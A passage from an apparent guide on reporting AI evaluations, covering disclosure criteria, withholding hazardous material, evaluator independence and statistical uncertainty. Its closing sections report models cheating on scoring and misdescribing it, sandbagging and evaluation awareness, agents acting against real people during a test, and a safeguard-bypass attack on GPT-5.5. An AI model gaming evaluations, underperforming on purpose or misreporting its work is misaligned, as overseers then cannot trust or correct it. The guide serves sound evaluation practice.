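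A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet all of them. For example, a multiple-choice test doesn't need a grader, and a test with a human baseline doesn't need a justification for omitting one. The information must be in the model report. If a developer uses a public benchmark whose original paper gives the human scores, the developer still has to repeat them so that readers have everything in one place.

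The marks measure only how well a test is reported. A developer could earn full marks for a poor test by describing it thoroughly, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the marks to judge whether a model is safe. Adding up the points can also mislead, because a report loses as many points for leaving out the forecast as for leaving out the model version, which readers need far more. Readers can learn more from which criteria a report misses than from its total.

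The criteria on interpretation address Stein-Perlman's complaint that developers didn't make clear what would have changed their conclusions. A developer must also disclose how long the relevant team had to think about the results, which matters because some have allowed only hours or days. A developer can report this in one sentence, and few readers would think to ask for it.

STREAM lets developers leave out hazardous details, such as how to acquire a weapon or defeat a safeguard, without losing marks. To do so, they must give those details to an independent third party, for example a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. They can also black out the dangerous parts of a sample question if readers can still see how complex the task is. STREAM doesn't specify in much detail what the third party's statement should cover.

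### The shorter Canadian list

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's 2026 post applies to all evaluators and any subject. The institute wants reports to cover at least five items: the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model or system and its settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. It wants detail in proportion to the risk.

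Both lists cover purpose, method, version and uncertainty. STREAM goes further on what the results mean, with criteria for a human baseline, a statement of what result would have changed the conclusion, and an account of disagreements, none of which the Canadian list requires. However, STREAM has no general criterion for conflicts of interest. It covers the affiliations of human graders and the developer's part in creating a test, but a report could get full marks without disclosing who paid the outside evaluator.

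The Canadian AI Safety Institute is also more specific about some technical details. It asks evaluators to report the equation or code behind a score, the version and prompt of any model that acts as judge, and the languages in the dataset. It also asks how far people checked automatic measures, because a model that counts refusals may make the same mistake repeatedly.

The Canadian list is probably enough for most evaluations, but anyone who claims that a model is or isn't dangerous should use STREAM and add a statement about funding and other ties. STREAM's developers expect most of its criteria to also apply to fields such as cybersecurity. They are more cautious about human uplift studies, which need more detail about the participants and task design.

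### What to hold back, and from whom

The Canadian institute favours openness by default but names three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold. These materials carry different risks, so evaluators should withhold them from different people.

The first is hazardous content, such as questions and answers about making a weapon. The public shouldn't see these, but a vetted government laboratory might need to. Evaluators can instead publish an explanation of how they created and checked the questions, along with harmless examples.

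Attack methods may also be held back, because a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would serve as instructions for anyone who wanted to do the same. The developer needs that account to repair the weakness, and government institutes may need it too.

Even harmless test questions can be worth withholding, mainly from developers, because published questions may end up in the training data of later models. SecureBio keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody outside, and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on its other tasks. A much higher score on the other tasks suggests that those tasks have leaked. SecureBio also uses canary strings, unusual pieces of text that make a leak easier to trace. It gives developers only overall results, so that they can't work out which tasks to train for.

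Nobody has settled how much of a test to hold back. The Canadian institute thinks it must be a large share, since a developer can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. Holding back that much leaves readers only a small part to inspect.

Companies have their own scheme for deciding who sees what. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* comes from an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, and it divides the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers:

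- Tier 1 is public. It includes the research question, the general method, the models tested, sample tasks, the main findings and the limitations. Evaluators who use a public benchmark should publish its method and results in full.
- Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. It includes complete threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and the techniques that testers used to strengthen the model.
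- Tier 3 is for the few who need the information to prevent harm, mainly the developer and sometimes government agencies. It includes specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets.

The tiers work well for hazardous content and attack methods but less well for leaked tests, because they rank the developer among the safest recipients. An evaluator who follows them may give the developer a private dataset that SecureBio would keep to itself.

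Many experts also thought evaluators should publish the techniques in Tier 2, which include scaffolding and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), but the forum found no consensus. It suggests giving only general principles or the number of hours that testers spent. For full credit, STREAM asks for prompts, settings and computing limits, unless they are too sensitive to publish. The ARC-AGI-3 scores support STREAM's position, since a reader who knew only that testers had spent 200 hours on the harness would not know what it did. A prompt that defeats a safeguard may well help an attacker, but evaluators can leave it out and still publish details that are unlikely to help one, such as the name of the harness or the number of attempts.

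The right tier can also depend on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide if the claim is true, and outsiders need the details to check it. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it means the public can examine reassuring results more closely than alarming ones. A report with few details therefore isn't necessarily careless.

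### The evaluator's independence

An outside evaluator usually depends on the developer for access to the model, and often for money. This creates an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter calls for these evaluators to have full control over what they write, to have no other significant business with the leading AI companies, and to receive no payment that depends on their findings.

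The forum also has a general standard for third-party evaluations, called AEF-1. SecureBio helped develop it and has published an account of how it applies the standard. Four parts of that account are directly relevant to how far readers can trust a result.

SecureBio asks for a model snapshot as close as possible to the product the public will use, and another without safety filters or safety training. It reports which versions it received and how long it had access to them, and it says publicly if that access was too limited for a proper assessment.

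SecureBio sometimes lets a company pay the cost of an assessment and sometimes accepts no money. It discloses which arrangement applied, and it never accepts payment that depends on the result. It does not allow developers to control its research through money or a role in the organisation.

SecureBio also chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. The developer sees a report before publication and can point out confidential business information. Where appropriate, SecureBio publishes its report alongside the developer's, so readers don't have to rely on what the developer chooses to include from it.

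SecureBio may redact hazardous material or protected intellectual property, but a developer has no authority to remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. Without a rule like this, a developer could commission ten tests and publish only the best six. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the missing material significantly affects its conclusions.

These commitments are easier to make than to enforce. In a separate report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. This protects trade secrets, but it is hard to know at the start what an assessor will need. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a contract that sets out access in advance and includes a way to request more if something unexpected comes up. It also warns that developers can weaken an assessment by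 controlling the evaluators' notes and records.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large loopholes. In his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling them. Its rules on friends and family are also lenient, and it lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret.

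Longer disclosure forms and stricter bans could probably fix most of these gaps, but not the one he raises about future access. An evaluator who wants to test a company's next model has a reason to go easy on this one, even if nobody has bribed or threatened them. No form can show whether that affected a report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators, which would keep them from growing too familiar with one company. Rotation could also make them worry less about being invited back, if they knew that another organisation would take the next turn anyway.

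Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a shared fund, which would make an evaluator less dependent on the company whose model it was testing. The money would still come from the industry, however, and the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund.

For now, an evaluation report should at least say who paid for the evaluation, who chose the tests, who read the draft and what changed afterwards. It should also say whether anyone involved owns shares in the developer or works for it, or expects to. The insurer's record covers most of this in three sentences. A conflict of interest gives readers a reason to look for a second result from someone without the same ties, though it doesn't make the score wrong.

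### Can a reader judge a redacted report?

STREAM includes a sample test question that asks for a detailed protocol to modify a pathogen, with the pathogen, the property and the main steps of the answer blacked out. Readers can still tell that the task requires a long practical procedure in a high-containment laboratory. According to a note, the question is about average in difficulty for the test, at the 54th percentile. This is enough to judge what sort of skill the test demands, but because of the redactions, readers have to trust the graders on whether the model's answer would work.

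Most of the setup record would remain after security-sensitive details were withheld. The version number, safeguards, numbers of questions and attempts, graders' qualifications and human baseline usually reveal little that is sensitive. If a developer leaves all of them out and cites security, readers have good reason to be suspicious.

The questions themselves and the attack prompts are harder to replace. Readers then need someone else to have seen them. "We removed some details for security reasons" doesn't help, because it doesn't reveal how much is missing. A more useful statement might be:

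> We removed the text of 120 questions and the names of two pathogens. A government institute read the complete report and all 120 questions. It agrees that the questions cover the laboratory skills listed above and that the removed text does not change our conclusion. It did not repeat the test or check the marking.

The institute, which has no product to sell, has judged the questions relevant, though that doesn't help a reader who distrusts the institute. For the marking, readers have only the evaluator's word, so they should look for how often the graders agreed, which the evaluator can publish safely.

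Some findings are both dangerous to publish and embarrassing for the developer. For example, an evaluator might discover a simple way past the safeguards of a model that millions of people use. Under SecureBio's practice, the developer can't remove the finding just because it is unfavourable. The Frontier Model Forum advises against publishing it until the developer has fixed the weakness, and even a general warning that some model has such a weakness may be too sensitive for the public. Both positions are reasonable, but a report that follows both can look complete while omitting its most important result.

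One solution is the time limit the forum suggests, which would allow wider sharing once the developer has repaired the fault, or after a set period such as 12 months. The evaluator, not the developer, should decide when that point has come. The evaluator could also include the same sentence in every report, whether or not it has found anything: "We publish security findings after a repair, or within 12 months." Readers would then know that the report may be incomplete, but attackers would learn nothing from the sentence.

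## Report how uncertain the numbers are

The insurer's tool answered 390 of 500 letters correctly, or 78%. Another 500 letters from the same months might have given 76% or 80%, so the evaluators should report a range with the score, usually a 95% confidence interval. Here the interval runs from 74.2% to 81.4%. If evaluators repeated a test many times and calculated such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The whole interval is below the insurer's minimum of 85%, so the tool is very unlikely to have missed the minimum just because of which letters were sampled.

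A score could change if evaluators chose different test items, ran the model again, or used a different prompt or harness. The grader may also mark some answers wrongly. A standard confidence interval covers the choice of items and the variation between runs, but not systematic grading errors or the choice of prompt and harness. Evaluators should therefore say which sources of uncertainty their interval includes.

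In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, brought several of the practices below into AI evaluation from the analysis of experiments in other sciences. His simplest recommendation is to print the number of questions and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) next to every score.

### An interval for one score

Suppose Model A answers 83 of 100 items correctly. With p for the score and n for the number of items, the standard error is:

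√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.83 × 0.17/100) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

Miller's 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 75.6% to 90.4%. This works well for thousands of items but less well for a hundred. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small tests with known true scores. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely for scores of 0% or 100%. For example, a model that gets all 20 items right gets an interval from 100% to 100%.

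Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which has this formula (z is 1.96 for 95%):

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For Model A, the centre is 81.8% and the half-width is 7.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 74.5% to 89.1%. The centre is a little below 83% because the formula pulls every score towards 50%, more strongly when the test is short. On long tests the two methods give almost the same answer, so evaluators can use Wilson's whenever the score is a simple share of correct answers.

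Safety tests often produce a score at the extreme. Imagine that an agent completes 60 independent runs without once deleting a file it should have kept. If its true failure rate were 5%, it would still get through all 60 runs with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 4.9%

When no run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to one in a thousand, the evaluators would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. "We saw no failures in 60 runs, so the failure rate could still be about 5%" is therefore much better than "the agent does not delete files". The runs also have to be independent and varied, because 60 runs of one instruction are poor evidence about other instructions.

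### This benchmark, or questions like it?

If Model A gives the same answers every time, its score on these 100 items is 83%, with no uncertainty. The interval from 74.5% to 89.1% describes the uncertainty in its expected score on other items of the same kind.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formally separates the two quantities, calling them "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". This report uses "score" where the paper uses "accuracy". The benchmark score is the expected result on a fixed set of questions, and the generalised score is the expected result on all the questions that could have been in the set.

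Evaluators often report one number without saying whether it is the benchmark score or the generalised score. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, is valid for the generalised score but makes the interval for the benchmark score too wide. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, points out that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark even when their generalised scores do not.

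Most readers care about the generalised score, because few will ever need answers to the exact questions in the benchmark. But that score relies on the big assumption that the questions represent a wider population. The insurer drew its letters at random from 9,200 real ones, so it knows what population the sample represents. Benchmark developers usually write or collect questions without drawing them from any list, and Miller's formulas treat them as a sample from a hypothetical, unseen population. If the questions are unusually easy or cover only part of the subject, the interval will be in the wrong place, however carefully the evaluators calculate it.

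NIST AI 800-3 also tries out generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the chance p of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The method treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a shared distribution and estimates them together with the models' abilities. The data were the results of 22 language models on three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

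On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave much the same generalised scores as simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. They also estimated how hard each question was for the 22 AI models tested. Chemistry questions were particularly difficult, and the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to the estimates.

Mixed models can also split the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The average doesn't show that results on the table task varied more between questions, but were more consistent on the same question, than results on the argument task.

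The method requires more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them. NIST claims the extra precision only when the statistical model is well specified. An evaluator with one AI model and 100 items probably gains little from the method, but should at least say which of the two scores the interval is for.

### Related items

Reading tests often include several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so five such questions carry less information than five unrelated ones.

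Suppose Model A's 100 items come in 20 groups of 5, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. With m items in each group and correlation r, the standard error grows by this factor:

√(1 + (m − 1)r) = √(1 + 4 × 0.5) = √3 = 1.73

The standard error rises from 3.8 to 6.5 points. The 100 items give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and a Wilson interval based on 33 items runs from roughly 67% to 92%.

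Miller gives a formula for groups of any size and applies it to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 588 groups of questions, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed. Evaluators can't guess how much grouping matters, so they should calculate its effect and report the number of groups beside the number of questions. When there are few groups, even the adjusted interval tends to be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian method designed for grouped data worked at every size they tried.

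Human baselines have the same problem. The insurer's eight staff members each answered 25 of the 200 letters, so one careless person could lower the results on all 25.

### Comparing two models

Model B answers 87 of the same 100 items correctly. Its Wilson interval, 79.0% to 92.2%, overlaps with Model A's. This overlap doesn't show that there is no real difference, though many readers would conclude that it does. The uncertainty of the difference is smaller than the two separate uncertainties added together, because both scores are unlikely to be off by a lot in opposite directions at once. The models also answered the same items, and a hard item tends to lower both scores without affecting the gap.

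Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when there is strong evidence that one model is better. If Model A gets 830 of 1,000 items right and Model B gets 870, their intervals overlap between 84.8% and 85.2%. But if Model B solved 50 items that Model A missed, and Model A solved 10 that Model B missed, equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in a million tests.

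The right test for 100 items compares the models item by item:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 82 | 1 |
| Model A wrong | 5 | 12 |

The 94 items on which the models agree don't show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 6 would be like a coin toss. The chance of 5 or more heads in 6 tosses is (6 + 1)/64, or 0.109. Either model could have come out ahead, so the evaluators double this to get an exact p-value of 0.22, which means equally good models would differ at least this much in about 22% of tests. The evaluators should report that Model B scored 4 points higher and that the test was too small to show whether it is better.

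Pairing the items also cuts the standard error of the difference from 5.0 points to 2.4. Miller therefore recommends publishing paired differences and their standard errors whenever a report compares models. Outsiders need the four counts in the table to calculate the paired standard error, because the two models' total scores aren't enough. Publishing the counts reveals nothing about secret test questions.

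Evaluators can also work out beforehand how many items they need. Under Miller's formula, a test that should detect a true difference d four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, needs this many items:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d²

Here v is the variance of the item-by-item differences, which is 0.058 for Models A and B. The evaluators would need nearly 290 items to detect a 4-point gap, so a 100-item test was unlikely to be enough.

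### Variation between runs

Many evaluators run an agent once on each task and report the share it solved. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much that share varies by chance. The researchers ran three open models with two harnesses on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of model, harness and setting, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A 2-point improvement reported after a single run may therefore be due to chance.

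Some evaluators try to remove the variation between runs by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Scores still varied at that setting because of rounding and the way servers process requests together. One model's average also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so the evaluators had in effect tested a different configuration. Miller had already advised against changing the temperature just to get steadier numbers.

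Running each item several times and averaging the results is better. With K runs per item, the variance of the score is:

(variance between items + variance within items/K)/n

In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is evenly spread, two runs of each item cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds there, because the variance from the choice of items remains. Treating five runs of 100 items as 500 independent items makes the interval too narrow, so evaluators must average the runs for each item before they calculate the standard error.

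### What an average leaves out about reliability

Suppose two agents both score 60% on 100 tasks. One solves the same 60 tasks on every run. The other has a 60% chance of solving each task, so over five runs it solves about 99 tasks at least once but only about 8 every time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). A company could give the consistent agent those 60 tasks and people the rest, but someone would have to check everything the erratic agent did.

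*ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation tasks, shows how large the gap can be. Its developers ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Average score | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 18 | 7 |
| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 18 | 6 |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 11 | 1 |

Someone who needs the agent to work unattended should look at the last column. (Whether a developer may headline its best run is a separate matter.)

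*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton, is the widest study of the problem. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, after leaving out 24 that contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The study measured reliability separately from the average score, by checking whether agents gave consistent results, coped with disruptions and could predict when they were likely to fail.

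To measure consistency, they took the share of runs in which an agent solved a task, p, and calculated (2p − 1)². A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves three times out of five scores 0.04. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs per task, this measure somewhat overstates consistency, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average about 0.2 instead of 0.

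Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even as average scores rose. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Users need to know this when deciding whether to check an answer.

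Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they argue that reliability still needs attention because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. This seems right for now, though it matters less on any test where models score close to 100%. The study's main weakness is that it used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. The researchers also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may have made agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

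Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks evaluators to report how much results vary between runs of each task, and to report the worst outcomes as well as the average. An agent that formats one reply in a hundred badly has the same average score as one that deletes a customer's records once in a hundred runs. The comment also suggests that 90% consistency may be enough when a person reviews the work but not when the agent acts alone. The insurer's staff read every draft, so the insurer can tolerate less consistency than a company that sends replies automatically.

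### Grader error as a number

Suppose the insurer had used an AI grader, which passed 455 of the 500 drafts, or 91%. To find out how often the grader is wrong, claims staff mark another 200 drafts from the same months by hand. They find 156 correct drafts, of which the AI grader passes 153, so its sensitivity is 0.98. Of the 44 incorrect drafts it rejects only 15, so its specificity is 0.34. The insurer can use these figures to correct the score:

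(0.91 + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.25/0.32 = 0.78

The corrected score of 78% is very uncertain. The sample has only 44 incorrect drafts, so the true specificity could easily be 0.27 or 0.41, which would make the corrected score 72% or 82%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends intervals that cover the uncertainty in the hand-marked sample as well as in the test itself. The corrected score here has a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 3 points for the 200 hand-marked drafts alone. Because the grader is so poor, the insurer should ignore it and report the staff's marks. Correction is more useful when the grader is good and hand-marking is expensive.

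*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that a grader may be more lenient towards one model than another, so evaluators should not assume that the grader's error rates on one model's answers apply to both. When two models are nearly tied, even a small bias left after correction can make the worse one appear better. Evaluators should state whether scores are raw or corrected, how many answers people marked and whether the grader's errors were measured separately for each model.

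The correction assumes the staff's marks are correct, but people make mistakes too. In the original test, the insurer's two handlers disagreed on 8% of drafts.

### Choices that no interval covers

A standard confidence interval can't include the effect of choosing a different prompt, harness or scoring rule, because evaluators don't pick these at random from all the reasonable options. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 37 points apart because of the harness, and readers could not have learned that from an interval around either score. Adding more items only narrows the interval around the same, possibly misleading, score.

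Evaluators should repeat the test, or part of it, with other reasonable choices and report every result. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction five ways without changing its meaning. Most models performed well despite deliberate technical faults such as failed tool calls, but many did worse when the instruction was reworded. Evaluators should present such results as a list or a range and name the conditions. They shouldn't call the range a confidence interval, since nobody knows how often a range of hand-picked conditions would contain the true value.

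### Reporting a null result

When a test finds no significant difference, there may be none, or the test may have been too small to detect one. The biology trial by Active Site, mentioned earlier as the only one SecureBio considers large enough, shows how to tell readers which conclusions remain open.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

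A good summary of the main result would be:

Four of 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

The interval makes it unlikely that the models multiplied the completion rate by more than about 2.5 under these conditions, but it is compatible with a doubling, no change or a reduction. In percentage points, the same counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 to a rise of about 7, which excludes the improvement the researchers had planned for, from 18.8% to 40.4%.

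Because so few participants finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. They estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. The interval for the main result has the same upper limit by coincidence. For completing the core tasks, the Bayesian analysis gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

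The pooled estimate suggests a modest benefit, with a probability of about 85% that the effect on a typical task is positive. It deserves less weight than a planned analysis, because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished. Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect, so the results support neither the headline "AI models help novices by 40%" nor the headline "AI models don't help novices".

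The published abstract says that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion" of complex procedures. This describes the observed counts fairly, but some readers will take it to rule out a doubling of the odds of success. The paper reports further on that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It also warns against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better tools or more practised users could change it.

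## State the limits of the result and word the main finding

A confidence interval shows how much a result could vary by chance. Most other sources of error in a test push the result in one direction, and adding items doesn't correct them, so evaluators have to describe them in words.

### What to write about a limit

For each limit, readers need to know what is wrong, which way it pushes the result, by how much (if anyone knows) and whether the conclusion survives. The insurer could write:

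> Our 500 letters date from October to December, when 4% of letters concern travel claims, compared with about 15% in summer. The tool got 10 of the 20 travel letters right, so we expect it to score about 75% in summer instead of 78%. Our conclusion would not change, because even if every travel draft were correct, the summer score would be about 82%, below our minimum of 85%.

The head of customer service can now stop worrying about travel claims. Evaluators often don't know how large an effect a fault had, and "we did not measure this" is an acceptable entry. They should still say whether the conclusion holds, because they know better than any reader how much it depends on the fault.

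A stock caveat that would fit any report doesn't help readers interpret the result. When UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests, it wrote that the incident "should be interpreted with caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. That caveat doesn't help readers decide whether the incident was more or less serious than it looked. UK AISI also published plenty of detail, so readers had more than the caveat to rely on.

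OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks outside evaluators to state which claim the test was designed to support and to give evidence that the result is valid. It names five hazards: models exploiting the scoring, refusals, contamination, broken test items and deliberate underperformance. Evaluators should explain how they looked for each one and how any confirmed cases changed the score.

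This is good advice, but OpenAI is giving it to people who test its own models. Its list of hazards leaves out short access to the model and restrictions on what evaluators may publish, both of which a developer controls. The advice also leaves open how to evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave.

### Why direction depends on the claim

If testers spend an afternoon on work that needs a week, their score for a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities will be too low. When they test the model's safeguards, the same lack of time means they will get through less often, so the safeguards will look stronger than they are. Both errors make the model seem less dangerous than it is, even though one score is too low and the other too high. Evaluators should therefore explain how a fault affects the conclusion as well as the score.

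The table gives the usual directions. A "safety result" here is any result about how safely a model behaves or how well its safeguards hold.

| Fault | Capability score | Safety result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Too reassuring if the testers' attacks were weak |
| Contamination | Too high | Too reassuring if the model trained on the same scenarios |
| Exploiting the scoring | Too high | Too reassuring if a shortcut earns a "safe" mark |
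| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Too reassuring if it hides a dangerous ability |
| Evaluation awareness | Too low if the model holds back | Usually too reassuring, but too alarming if the model misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real |
| Short or restricted access | Usually too low | Too reassuring, because testers find fewer failures |
| Test too easy | Too low for the strongest models | Too reassuring about harder situations |

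UK AISI's experts built their own harness to test GPT-5.5's safeguards and found an attack that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI says a test with simpler prompts could have supported only a claim about resistance to simple prompts. It also says that testers with far more resources than a real attacker may exaggerate the danger.

### Estimating the size of the effect

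Weak elicitation is often the easiest fault to measure, because evaluators can repeat part of the test with more resources. UK AISI did this on its cyber tasks by varying the limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It expressed the results as a time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model can complete with a given reliability, here 80%. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 2-hour figure alone would badly mislead readers worried about a well-funded attacker.

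Extra computing doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Evaluators should check whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out, rather than assume that a bigger budget would have raised it. If it was still rising, they should call the result a lower bound, which shows that the model can do at least this well but doesn't rule out that it could do better.

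OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less careful. It calls the whole set of capability evaluations a lower bound, which is close to a stock caveat and may be wrong for any test where contamination has inflated the scores.

The card deals with refusals much better. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. Counting every refusal or evasive answer as correct raised the score to 90.00%. Astra's real ability probably lies between these two scores, so nobody can conclude from this test that it falls short of the experts. On a virology test, the same adjustment raised the score from 55.78% to 63.11%. Both figures are far above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, so the refusals don't change the conclusion.

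The effect of contamination is harder to estimate. UK AISI estimated that Astra can solve competition mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning at a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, with 50% reliability. The estimate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 3.6 minutes. UK AISI warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure, but did not say by how much. Testing on newly written problems of the same difficulty would help to measure the effect. Meanwhile, "Astra is better at this than its predecessor" is a safer claim than "Astra's horizon is 31 minutes", because it would be wrong only if contamination accounted for the entire gap, which is more than eightfold.

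Models also exploit the scoring, for example by finding a file of answers instead of solving the problem. Counting all of GPT-5.4's successes, METR, an independent evaluation organisation, would have estimated its time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of these successes came from shortcuts, and excluding those cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Evaluators should publish both figures and explain what they excluded, since people can reasonably disagree about which shortcuts count as cheating.

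Careful review can't guarantee that no cheating remains. Every model that UK AISI tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no published result includes successful cheating. They need that qualification because reviewers can only exclude cheating they recognise. Asking the model doesn't solve the problem, because models often failed to acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

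Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder still to rule out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these runs, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour, compared with none of the runs without the threat. OpenAI is right to report both results, since the model may have answered honestly only because it thought someone was checking.

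According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), UK AISI had found that models could underperform when testers told them to, but had no evidence yet that they did so of their own accord. This earlier evidence is mildly reassuring, but CMS published it in January, before Astra and several other strong models came out, so it is weak evidence about those models.

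Evaluators can partly check whether evaluation awareness affected a result by leaving out the runs in which a model voices suspicion that it is being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. But Astra's reasoning also showed signs of suspicion more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, the reduction was about 57%, so the conclusion still held. This check would miss any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

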